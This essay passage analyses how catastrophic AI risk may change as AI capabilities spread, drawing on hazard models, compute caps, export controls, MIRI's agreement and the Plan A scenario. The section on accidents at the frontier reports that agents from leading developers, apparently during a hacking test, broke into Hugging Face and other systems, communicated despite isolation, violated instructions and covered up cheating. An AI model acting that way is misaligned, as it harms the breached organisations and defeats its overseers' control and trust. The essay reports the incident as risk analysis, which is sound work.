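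The number of people who want to cause harm can also change for reasons unrelated to the price of AI. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* splits the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into the rate of attempts, their chance of success and their severity. It concludes that more wars among smaller powers would probably increase this expected harm, with the clearest effect on the chance of success.

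The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026), by Juelich, Stephen Casper and two others, ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack may happen. To count as major in the paper, an attack must kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or do damage worth over $1 billion. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Casper says he expects the first one to involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one, and sees a credible risk within "months, or a year or two, if not now".

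This expectation about the type of model would be wrong if the first major attack came through a well-guarded closed model. It is a fairly modest prediction, because it rules out only the models that are hardest to misuse. If it is right, the number of actors in the hazard should be the number who can reach a weakly guarded model, which could grow even if every leading developer improved its safeguards. Casper says that retraining an open model to remove its safeguards or sharpen its harmful capabilities costs a few thousand dollars at most. People can also skip the retraining and download one of about 15,000 uncensored models from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models.

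### Accidents at the frontier

In 2026, AI agents built by four leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) broke into hundreds of systems belonging to American and Australian companies and public bodies, according to the Harvard Gazette. An agent is an AI system that carries out a long task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. These were the most serious incidents with AI agents that year, and they involved neither terrorists nor small developers.

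In the best-known case, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test in July broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a sceptical essay in Breakthrough Journal by two writers on technology and the environment, finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. But it accepts that they violated instructions, hacked into outside databases and covered up cheating, and that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. Whether the agents had anything like intentions makes little difference to the hazard, because a developer lost control of its own system either way.

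These incidents suggest that the hazard has two parts, which can change independently. One comes from the leading developers, who run the most capable systems and try things nobody has tried before. There are only a few of them, so their part of the hazard depends mostly on how capable their systems are, how many agents they run and how careful they are. Preventing other people from getting access would do little to reduce it. The other part grows as more people get systems that can do serious harm.

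So far, the record of accidents points mostly to the first part. But leading developers watch their systems closely, and outside investigators examined at least one of their failures. An agent that escaped from a small company's server might go unnoticed, or its victim might not realise that AI was involved. Open models have also lagged behind the leading ones, so fewer people have had systems that could do the same damage. Casper expects open models to match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by about Christmas 2026.

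The part of the hazard that is larger now may not stay larger. Suppose the frontier hazard stays at 0.3% a year, while the hazard from spread starts at 0.05% and doubles every two years. At first, the leading developers account for six-sevenths of the total. The two parts are equal after about five years. After ten years, spread contributes 1.6% a year, more than five times as much as the frontier. The frontier hazard could also rise as the leading systems become more capable.

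### What survival so far can teach

Nobody has caused a catastrophe with AI yet, which is some evidence that the yearly risk is low. Suppose someone thinks the risk is constant and equally likely to be 0.1% or 2% a year. Their expected risk is the average, 1.05%. Each year without a catastrophe makes the lower figure more plausible, because such a year is more likely if the risk is 0.1% than if it is 2%.

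The chance of surviving 100 years is e^(−0.1), or 90%, at the lower hazard and e^(−2), or 14%, at the higher one. After 100 safe years, the probability that the hazard is 2% has therefore fallen from 50% to 14/(90 + 14), or about 13%. The expected hazard is now

0.13 × 2% + 0.87 × 0.1% = 0.35%

The estimate has fallen by two-thirds because people have learned more about how safe the world already was, even though it has not become any safer.

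AI has a much shorter record. Fewer than four years have passed since GPT-4 came out, and four safe years would lower the expected hazard only from 1.05% to 1.01%. Bostrom thinks luck, not careful policy, explains why humanity has not yet invented a technology that destroys its inventors. A few years without a disaster are not enough to tell whether AI is safe or we have been lucky.

A long record is much less reassuring if the spread of AI is changing the hazard itself, because the calculation assumes that the coming years will be like the past ones. Compare a flat hazard of 0.1% with one that starts at 0.01% and doubles every two years:

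| | Flat hazard | Rising hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ten safe years | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Yearly hazard after 10 years | 0.1% | 0.32% |
| Yearly hazard after 20 years | 0.1% | 10% |

Ten safe years are almost equally likely in both cases, so they provide almost no evidence about which case is true. Yet after another ten years, the hazard in one case is a hundred times the hazard in the other. In the higher-hazard case, someone who expected the first decade's low hazard to continue through the second would be badly wrong.

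Smaller disasters would reveal more, because they should happen more often. If there were on average 100 attacks of the size that Casper and his co-authors describe for every catastrophe, a 0.1% hazard would mean one such attack every ten years, and a 2% hazard two a year. The chance of three years without any would be 74% at the lower hazard and only 0.2% at the higher one. Starting from the same even odds between the two hazards, those three years would cut the expected hazard to 0.11%, lower than it would be after a century without a catastrophe. A growing number of smaller attacks could also reveal a rising hazard before a catastrophe happened. But the ratio of 100 to one is invented, and for pathogens it could be much lower, since an attack that works at all may spread far beyond its first victims.

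## What could keep the hazard flat or bring it down

The hazard rises only if nothing offsets the growing number of actors with access to dangerous systems. Defenders can use the same systems as attackers, governments can prepare for a capability before it spreads, and richer societies can spend more on protection. Any of these could keep the hazard flat, but only if it works fast enough.

### Using the adaptation window

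A dangerous capability usually appears first in the leading closed models. Cheaper or open models have taken four to seven months to catch up in hacking, and until they do, defenders can use the leading models to find and fix their own weak points. If catching up takes W months and deploying defences takes D months, people are exposed for D − W months, or not at all if D is shorter than W.

This makes a steady lag more valuable than it looked earlier. The lag only postpones the danger unless defenders use the time to prepare. If they prepare well, the capability may do little harm when it spreads.

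Suppose the window is six months and defences take nine (both numbers are invented). Each new capability brings three months of exposure, after which the danger passes. If a new capability appears once a year, people are exposed a quarter of the time, and the hazard goes up and down without a rising trend. If one appears every six months, they are exposed half the time, and if one appears every three months, all the time. The hazard can therefore rise even if defenders eventually deal with every danger, because AI progress speeds up while hospitals and power companies install updates no faster than before.

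### Patches and vaccines

The WannaCry attack of 2017 shows how long each step of a cyber defence can take. The US National Security Agency had found a flaw in Windows and reportedly kept it secret for more than five years in order to exploit it. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. A month later, hackers published the agency's attack code, and on 12 May, 59 days after the patch, WannaCry used it to lock more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, disrupting about a third of England's hospital trusts. On 27 June, 105 days after the patch, another attack, NotPetya, infected computers that still hadn't been updated, though it also had other ways of spreading.

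AI is already shortening the first two steps, finding a flaw and writing the patch. In the 2025 final of a contest held by DARPA, the US defence research agency, automated systems found 86% of the flaws the organisers had planted, and took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. Installing patches is harder to speed up. A hospital can't restart a scanner during an examination, and some industrial machines run for decades on software that nobody maintains. A window of four to seven months is long enough for an organisation that updates every month, but not for one that still hadn't installed Microsoft's patch after 105 days.

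Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. If AI helps them turn that information into an attack within hours, organisations that install patches slowly could be worse off than before.

In biology, defence takes longer. The Chinese authorities reported a cluster of pneumonia cases on 31 December 2019, some weeks after people first fell ill with COVID-19, and scientists published the virus's genome about ten days later. Moderna gave its vaccine to the first volunteer on 16 March 2020. Testing took most of the rest of the year, and Britain began vaccinating the public on 8 December, eleven months after the genome appeared. It took nearly another year to give half the world's people a first dose.

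CEPI, a foundation that pays for vaccine research, wants to cut the time between sequencing a pathogen's genome and having a vaccine to 100 days. That would save many lives, but an outbreak that doubles every five days grows from one case to about a million in that time.

The adaptation window is also less useful in biology. A software company can repair a flaw before anyone exploits it, but nobody can make a vaccine against a pathogen that a terrorist has yet to design. Preparation therefore has to work against many pathogens. Testing wastewater for new viruses, storing good masks, cleaning indoor air and keeping vaccine factories ready all do this, but they take years to set up. A window of a few months is too short unless most of the work is already under way when the capability appears.

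### When both sides invest more

Even if defenders have time to act, AI may help attackers more. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) model ground invasions and attacks on software. In both cases, as both sides invest more, the extra investment helps the attacker at low levels and the defender at high ones. For example, when two small armies face each other across a long border, the defender leaves gaps that an invader can get through, but with enough soldiers on both sides, the defender can cover the whole border.

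A simplified version of the software case shows why the balance can turn. A program has ten flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have the same chance p of finding any one of them. The attacker can break in through a flaw that they have found and the defender has missed, which for any one flaw has a chance of p × (1 − p). The chance that there is at least one such flaw is

1 − (1 − p × (1 − p))^10

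| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker can break in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9.5% |

If AI improves attackers' and defenders' tools equally, the hazard from hacking could rise for some years and then fall, even if the number of attackers doesn't change. At first, better tools mostly help the attacker, who needs to find only one flaw. Once both sides can find nearly every flaw, the defender has repaired nearly all the ones the attacker knows about.

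It is unclear where the world is on this curve now. The table also assumes that the defender's tool is as good as the attacker's, that the owner installs every repair immediately, and that no new code is added. Programmers who use AI to write more software may add flaws as fast as others remove them. Small firms and town councils may not look for flaws at all.

I expect the result to carry over least well to pathogens. The human body has no short list of weaknesses that doctors could repair in advance, so better tools for both attackers and defenders may never give defenders the advantage.

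### Adapting to capabilities that have spread

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) observe that controlling who develops and gets AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. So they also recommend adaptation, which means reducing the harm that follows from a given capability at a given level of spread. People can avoid a harmful use, defend against it, or remedy its effects afterwards.

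For an attack on a power grid, the police can try to deter the attacker (avoidance), the grid company can separate its control systems from the internet (defence), and engineers can keep spare transformers and practise restarting the grid by hand (remedy). Avoidance reduces the chance that someone attempts an attack. Defence makes an attempt more likely to fail. Remedy limits the damage after an attack succeeds, for example by shortening a blackout from six months, which might be a catastrophe, to two days, which is not. The effects of the three can multiply, so if each one halves the risk, together they cut it to an eighth. That would offset three doublings in the number of actors.

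Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which society identifies a risk, chooses a response and carries it out. They use *resilience* to mean the ability to keep doing this as new capabilities arrive.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) go further in *AI as Normal Technology*. They think AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, and they want AI policy to centre on resilience. They object to relying on non-proliferation, or keeping the technology out of most people's hands, because it is hard to enforce and leaves society brittle. If a government has counted on nobody else having a capability, a single leak defeats its policy. They also point out that the text of a request often isn't enough to determine whether it is harmful. An email that asks a customer to update their details may be marketing or fraud, depending on who sends it. Email providers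 and banks are therefore better placed to stop the fraud than the model's developer.

This argument is persuasive for fraud and for most hacking, where defenders see many attacks and learn from each. It is weaker for a pathogen that could kill millions on its first release, because resilience grows largely through experience of smaller failures. Relying on resilience is also in some tension with the forecast of slow adoption. If organisations take decades to adopt AI because they have to change habits, rules and equipment, defenders will be slow to adopt it too, while a criminal can use a downloaded model without anyone's approval.

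### The July 2026 letter on open weights

On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which asked US policymakers not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. It had 32 signatories that day (Xinhua, *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models*, 2026) and 235 by 2 August (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). OpenAI and Google also signed, although most of their models are closed. Axios noted that Anthropic did not sign.

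The companies accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers can't control a model after releasing it and modified copies are hard to trace. Their main security argument is that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to detect and simulate attacks. They add that many independent teams can examine an open model and find its weaknesses. Microsoft and the other signatories also warn, in the text on Microsoft's website, that closed models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders can't detect, so relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure".

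They had a recent example. CBS News reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that month, Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading closed models, but the models' safeguards misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face had to use a Chinese open model instead, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026).

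The incident shows that an adaptation window helps only those defenders who can use the leading models. If a closed developer refuses their requests or charges more than they can pay, they will be no better prepared when the window ends. But Hugging Face needed a model that would do security work for a known company with a legitimate purpose. Closed developers could meet that need by registering defenders and relaxing the safeguards for them, without giving the same model to everyone else.

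The signatories' case for comparable models is also limited to cyberattacks, and it would be a mistake to extend it to biology. A repair to a widely used program protects everyone who installs it, so one defender with a good open model can counter many attackers. If someone uses an open model to design a pathogen, other people can't protect themselves just by downloading the same model, because a countermeasure would still take months of laboratory work, trials and manufacturing.

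Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a few days later. He disagreed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, writing that the opposite seemed "at least as likely". Both sides have money at stake, because Nvidia sells chips to users of open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

### When the hazard can fall far enough

Repairs and vaccines deal with one danger at a time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider whether the total hazard could fall fast enough to keep cumulative risk finite, which is necessary for civilisation to last indefinitely.

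If the yearly hazard starts at h and falls by a constant fraction d each year, the cumulative hazard over all time is h/d. A hazard that starts at 0.5% and falls by 1% a year adds up to 0.5, which gives a 61% chance of surviving forever. If it falls by only 0.1% a year, the total is 5 and the chance is 0.7%. A hazard that falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the time elapsed, falls too slowly to leave any chance of surviving forever. It adds as much risk between years 100 and 200 as between years 200 and 400, and each further doubling of t adds the same amount, so the total grows without limit.

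If technological development stops at a risky level, catastrophe is eventually certain, but it may be far off. At a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe, the figure Trammell and Aschenbrenner use for the present, a world without further progress would have an even chance of lasting about 690 years. They also doubt that going back to the conditions of 1924, for example, would help. The world might be safer for a while, but it would have to go through the nuclear standoffs and the dangers of new biotechnology again.

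In their simplest model, the hazard depends only on the level of technology. Faster progress then reduces cumulative risk, because people spend less time at each dangerous level. A period with a yearly hazard of 0.5% adds 0.1 to cumulative risk if it lasts 20 years, but only 0.05 if it lasts ten. People might see the yearly hazard rise sooner and blame faster progress, even though the total risk had fallen.

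All this assumes that the hazard will eventually fall. Their economic model offers a reason why it might. It uses the hazard formula introduced earlier, constant × A^α × x^β. Technology, A, is measured by how much people could consume if they spent nothing on safety, and x is the share they keep, so actual consumption, C, is A times x. The exponent α is the percentage by which the hazard rises when technology improves by 1%, and β is the percentage by which it falls when people cut x by 1%. Replacing x with C/A gives

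hazard = constant × A^(α−β) × C^β

If β is greater than α, society can lower the hazard by keeping its consumption constant and spending all further growth on safety. With α at 1 and β at 2, each doubling of technology then halves the hazard. If β is not greater than α, the hazard can fall only if consumption falls.

Whether people choose to spend that much depends on γ, a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. If γ is above 1, the hazard falls at a steady rate once people are rich enough, and long-run survival is possible. If γ is 1 or less, people still value extra consumption so much that the hazard levels off or falls only in inverse proportion to time, and long-run survival is impossible. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a conventional estimate. Growth models of this kind predict that societies give safety more weight over time, and *The Returns to Science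 in the Presence of Technological Risk* finds that prediction consistent with the data.

In their example, technology grows by 2% a year. The yearly hazard, now 0.1%, rises for about another 25 years and then falls. The long-run fall is only 0.4% a year, so the hazard takes more than 170 years to halve. Civilisation has about a 65% chance of lasting indefinitely. Advancing technology by ten years today would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

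### What faster progress can break

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexample, described at the start, safety improves on a fixed schedule while technology raises the hazard in proportion to (1 + t)^k. If the hazard starts at 0.5% and k is 0.5, the chance of surviving forever is 99%. If technology speeds up and k becomes 1.5, that chance drops to zero. The change would be hard to notice, because the chance of surviving the first century would still be 91%.

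Faster technology is fatal here because safety does not speed up with it. Vaccine trials, hospital updates and laws lag in this way to some extent. AI may design a vaccine in an afternoon, but doctors still have to wait to see whether the volunteers stay healthy.

They also warn that the benefit of speed comes from advancing every technology together. Supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce risk more than speeding up or slowing down everything. If the danger comes from developing technology rather than having it, faster progress can raise total risk, lower it or leave it unchanged. It raises the risk if, for example, running two dangerous experiments at once is riskier than running them one after the other and policy doesn't compensate.

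In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, growth makes the world safer partly by bringing severe regulation sooner, and they write that their result is not an argument against regulating risky technologies. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, misses these caveats when it concludes from their paper that risk is "outrun" rather than "eliminated by waiting."

How quickly safety can improve is also the main unknown in the model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026). A leading developer divides its computing power between serving customers, improving its models' capabilities, and researching safety. A regulator wants to cap the monthly hazard of irreversibly losing control over AI at about 1%. It also wants to delay no milestone by more than 12 months, so that a rival can't overtake the developer.

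Without safety research, the final model's hazard would be 57 times the cap, so researchers have to halve it 5.8 times. At the assumed productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months if all computing power goes to safety research, which makes 17.2 months the minimum for all of them. The time limit is 30 months, because development at full speed would take 18 and the regulator tolerates a delay of 12. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy can meet both the hazard cap and the time limit. One policy that can meet both starts with a long period of safety research and then follows the full-speed development path. Even at the lowest productivity at which this policy works, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed.

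The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the size of the improvement is illustrative. As Gan says, nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. The model also covers a single developer whose research protects all its later AI models. That reasonably describes danger at the frontier, but the research would do much less to stop someone who downloads an AI model and deliberately removes its safeguards.

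### One planner and many actors

The spread of AI gives two reasons to doubt Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument. The calculations below apply their formulas to a case they don't consider.

The first problem is that the wealth effect alone, at ordinary rates of economic growth, is far too slow. In their example, the hazard never rises by more than 2% a year. In the invented case from the start, where the number of actors doubles every two years, it rises by about 41% a year (35% if continuously compounded). With β at 2, society could hold the hazard flat only by halving x every four years. After 20 years, people would consume a thirty-second of what they could and spend the rest on safety, which no electorate would accept. Real defences could be much cheaper, since a patch or a wastewater test deals with one danger instead of reducing risk across the whole economy.

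The second problem is that a single planner sets x and counts all the harm from a catastrophe. Suppose instead that whoever decides on safety counts only one nth of it. In the formula for the best policy, the value of civilisation is then divided by n, and the hazard they choose is higher by a factor of

n^(β/(β + γ − 1))

With β at 2 and γ at 1.5, this is n^0.8. A government that considers only its own citizens, who are 5% of the world's population, has an n of 20 and would choose a hazard about 11 times as high. At an n of 100, the factor is about 40. These figures hold the value of civilisation constant and apply only while people still spend something on safety. If n stays constant, the hazard still falls in the long run, but from a higher level. If n grows by more than about 0.5% a year, the hazard rises.

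Not everyone who downloads a model sets safety policy, so n is closer to the number of governments than to the number of users. As long as governments can enforce their rules, the loss from having many governments is serious but limited. If they can't, the relevant decisions are made by companies and individuals, who each bear a tiny share of the harm, and n could be in the millions.

In a draft paper, *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, Currie (2026) finds that competition may lead teams building powerful AI to invest less in safety than a social planner would. A team with a large lead can sometimes choose the best level of safety and still win, but this is harder when the teams are close together. *The Economics of p(doom)* also says that a lack of coordination could prevent the hazard from falling.

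Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that if policy is not optimal, faster progress may reduce risk less than they find, or even increase it. They cite Shulman and Thornley (2024), who argue that current policy is far from optimal. They also cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, though they think this figure leaves out a great deal, such as the income people forgo because of safety rules.

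### Thorstad's objection

Many people who think the present danger is high also expect it to fall sharply after the current "time of perils". The philosopher Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, objects that they rarely give good reasons for expecting this fall. They think the risk is high because new technologies are so destructive, but future technologies will probably be even more powerful, which suggests that the risk will keep rising.

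He shows that the chance of survival depends heavily on how long the danger lasts. Someone with a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend has a 64% chance of living to Monday, and so has good reason to be careful. If the same daily risk lasted a year, they would almost certainly die whatever they did.

Thorstad finds the hope that humanity will become wiser too vague to justify expecting a large fall in risk. He takes the economic argument more seriously but has several doubts about an earlier version, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone. In that version the hazard grows with consumption, whereas the people most worried about AI and engineered pathogens think it grows with technology. Spending more on safety may also not help if the safety technology is itself dangerous. For example, a system that can deflect an asteroid away from the Earth could also send one towards it. And since safety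 benefits everyone, each country would prefer to let others pay for it.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that their current model withstands his criticism. I think they are right about the role of consumption. In the new formula, the hazard depends directly on technology, and it can still rise and then fall even though every advance would raise it if policy stayed the same. They have therefore shown that the hazard can decline under assumptions that someone worried about AI could accept.

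The answer is less convincing on who pays, because a model with one planner can't show that many governments and companies will spend enough. They also assume that β is greater than α. In their January 2025 slides, they agree that the time-of-perils claim has had surprisingly little defence "for its importance". Their paper explains why the hazard might fall one day, but it doesn't predict when. They chose the inputs to put the peak about 25 years from now and make the curve easy to read.

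## Whether controls can hold the hazard flat

Better defences and richer societies may eventually reduce the hazard, but nobody can say when. Until then, governments can try to stop the number of actors with dangerous systems from growing. Managing the hazard indefinitely requires controls that still work after ten or twenty years, even as AI keeps getting cheaper.

### What each control slows

Export controls on chips and caps on computation limit the computing power a developer can use. Security against theft and rules against releasing weights slow the spread of finished models. Limits on publishing or pursuing algorithmic research would slow the efficiency gains.

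Chips are easier to control than software or ideas because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce those chips. The United States has restricted exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to dozens of countries.

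An export control limits how many chips a country gets, but not how well its developers use them. If a control leaves them with a tenth of the computing power they would otherwise have, and algorithms improve 3x a year, it delays them in reaching any given capability by at most 2.1 years. Developers can also smuggle chips, make their own, or rent them abroad, which is why the US tightened its rules for Asian data centres in 2026.

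Even perfect security against theft protects the world only until another developer publishes the weights of an equivalent model. For models with equivalent hacking ability, that has recently taken four to seven months. Rules against releasing weights would work for longer if every capable developer obeyed them, but only until a developer outside the rules could afford to train such a model. In the long run, how long either measure works depends on the price of training.

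By late 2026, the controls in use were mostly export rules and voluntary steps, such as registering the users of the best hacking models or delaying a release by two weeks. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers who train a model with more than 10^25 operations, but they may still train it. Local opposition has also slowed the growth of computing power, though it wasn't planned as a control on AI. It stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

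### How long a compute cap lasts

A compute cap is a legal limit on the number of operations in a single training run. Suppose a dangerous model now needs R times the permitted computation, and algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of g each year. The cap keeps the model out of reach for t years, where

t = ln(R) / ln(g)

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Delay if the model needs 1,000 times the cap | Delay if it needs 10,000 times the cap |
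|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 17 years | 23 years |
| 3x | 6.3 years | 8.4 years |
| 6x | 3.9 years | 5.1 years |
| 10x | 3 years | 4 years |

A fixed cap therefore only delays the rise in the hazard, and the speed of research affects the delay more than the strictness of the cap does. If research advances at 3x a year, making the cap ten times stricter adds about two years, while slowing research to 1.5x a year adds almost eleven.

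The lower rates in the table apply to a dangerous model that nobody has trained yet. Once such a model exists, imitators can learn from its outputs, and efficiency gains of around 10x a year become plausible. Scher and colleagues give another reason to act before then: if people can cause catastrophic harm just by running a model, governments have to control its use as well as its training.

The delay may also end abruptly. Under a cap, the leaders can't pull ahead by spending more on a single training run, so other developers have time to catch up. Once a dangerous model can be trained within the cap, dozens of developers might be able to do so within months of one another. The hazard would then jump instead of climbing gradually as prices fall.

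To keep the model out of reach, regulators would have to lower the cap as fast as efficiency improves. If efficiency triples every year, a cap of 10^24 operations would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10^19 after ten years, which is about a sixth of the computation that went into AlphaFold, the protein model.

### Does a cap slow research too?

The table treats the speed of research as independent of the cap, but researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), model this with an equation that economists use for the growth of ideas:

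dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the computing power spent on experiments. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new improvements become to find as A rises. In steady growth, the percentage growth rate of A is λ/β times that of E. If E's growth rate halves, A's eventually halves too.

If experimental computing stops growing, efficiency still improves, but by a smaller percentage each year. Suppose efficiency was improving 3x a year just before the freeze. Using two invented values of β, a further thousandfold gain would take about 17 years if β is 0.25 and about 900 years if β is 1, compared with 6.3 years if efficiency kept improving 3x a year. In this model, freezing experimental computing would make a cap last much longer.

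But a cap on the size of a training run doesn't stop experiments, because a developer can use the same chips for a thousand small runs. Whether research slows depends on what those small runs can discover. The experiments on older and newer model designs suggested that most past gains appear only at large scale. If that is true of AI in general, researchers under a cap can't test the most valuable methods, and the methods they do find help little in runs of the permitted size.

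The appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* has a simple version of this. In the usual model, capability C is efficiency A times training computation T. In an extreme alternative,

C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose a cap holds T at 100 while A rises from 10 to 1,000. In the usual model, capability rises from 1,000 to 100,000. In the alternative model, it stops at 10,000, because once A passes 100, better algorithms need more computation than the cap allows.

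The appendix offers another explanation for the same evidence. Research may have favoured large runs because budgets were growing. Developers who expected to have ten times the computing power in two years had little reason to look for methods that help only small runs. Under a lasting cap, they would look for such methods, as academic researchers with small budgets already do to some extent.

One figure in the same paper supports this reply. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, by a factor of 700, or about 2.5x a year. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the gain can't come from replacing the older LSTM design. But the figure covers only one level of performance on one measure, and researchers may have found some of the methods while working on much larger models.

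A cap would probably slow research at first, since developers have built their methods around growing budgets. The length of the slowdown is much less certain, because the cap would give people an incentive to find a way around it.

AI systems that do research could shorten it further. The paper estimates that AI progress would speed itself up, without more computing power or staff, if each extra point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. A rough calculation from recent models gives 9%, and the figure seems to be rising. For now, AI agents quickly run out of easy improvements. In a METR test on speeding up the training of a small model, their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while human researchers kept finding improvements at a cost of about $2,500 for each 1%.

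### MIRI's agreement: restrict research as well

Because a cap erodes, Scher and colleagues at MIRI would restrict research as well. Their proposed agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require inspectors to approve and monitor any run above 10^22. Some existing models already exceed the upper limit, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times that many operations to train and whose weights anyone can download.

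Nobody could keep more computing power outside a monitored data centre than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025. Those chips would need two years at full speed to perform 10^24 operations, so a secret training run of that size would be impractical. But if the computation needed for a given capability fell to a third each year, after three years the same chips could train an equally capable model in 27 days. After 4.2 years, training that model would take less than 10^22 operations, and a developer could do it without telling anyone.

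The agreement therefore prohibits research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, including research on better AI chips and on ways to spread a training run across many small sites. Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work, though research on uses such as medical diagnosis could continue. Scher and colleagues think enforcement is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the prohibited research. They worry about sudden advances as well as the steady trend. By one estimate, the Transformer alone cut the necessary computation 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

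Under the agreement, intelligence agencies would look for covert projects by tracing chips through sales records and power use, and inspectors would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues don't assume that this would catch every project. They say it is hard to predict how well these measures would work, and they name secret state projects as one way the agreement could fail. Leaders might then have to choose between the risk that someone else is secretly building a superintelligence and the risk of building one themselves.

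The halt might have to last for decades. Scher and colleagues would lift it after alignment researchers had been solving problems for years and governments had strong controls on misuse. They write that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. How long a halt could hold also depends on who joins. They estimate that if the US stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a US–Chinese halt without global enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

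### Plan A: publish research and share the systems

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) is a year-by-year scenario of what the group thinks governments should do. In it, the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan to slow research, force AI companies to be more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries.

The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that developers would keep improving their models under a shared ceiling on capability. In the mid-2030s they would pause once the models matched the best human experts and use them to work on alignment. The controls therefore have to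 hold for about a decade, and possibly longer, because the pause could continue if alignment remained unsolved.

Unlike MIRI's agreement, Plan A requires developers to publish their research. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, argues in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that this would improve safety research and let outsiders see unsafe practices and the values that companies put into their AIs. But covert projects can read the publications too, so the plan gets most of its progress from adding chips and tries to hold back algorithmic progress. One of its authors writes in the comments under *Additional research for Plan A* that algorithms, unlike computing power, spread to covert projects.

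The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a rival using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to get a decisive advantage. That estimate depends heavily on slow algorithmic progress. To match what the other 98.5% of chips could do together, the rival would need algorithms about 66 times as efficient. Assuming it gets every improvement in the field, a rough calculation puts this at 3.8 years if efficiency triples each year, and just over ten if it grows 1.5x a year. The AI Futures Project's own model is more detailed, but a decade looks optimistic unless regulators succeed in slowing published algorithmic research.

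Plan A treats the leaders in AI as a danger as well as the followers, so it counts some spread as protection. Kokotajlo doesn't want a few chief executives or one president to control vast numbers of extremely capable AIs, since they could use them to take over a country. If many companies in many countries have equally good systems, more actors have powerful AI, but each would find it harder to seize power because the others can resist. Users can also choose between competing products, and AIs from different developers could monitor one another for misbehaviour.

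This works for a danger that depends on being ahead of everyone else, but it doesn't make a pathogen less deadly. Plan A deals with that problem by letting people everywhere use the systems while keeping the models in monitored data centres and banning new advanced open-weight models. In reply to a critic, Kokotajlo wrote that the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban. That may be true for seizures of power, but without the ban, people could again download systems that help with mass-casualty attacks, and the hazard from such attacks would keep rising.

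The plan's last principle is that governments should be able to reverse the progress. If the deal collapsed after ten years, developers would have ten or a hundred times as much computing power as before, and the race would go faster than if nobody had paused. Tom Davidson, who researches how AI could speed up its own development, compares these extra chips to "dry tinder". Under the plan, governments would destroy the data centres built under the deal if it broke down. But they can't destroy ten years of published algorithms, so the reversal would be incomplete.

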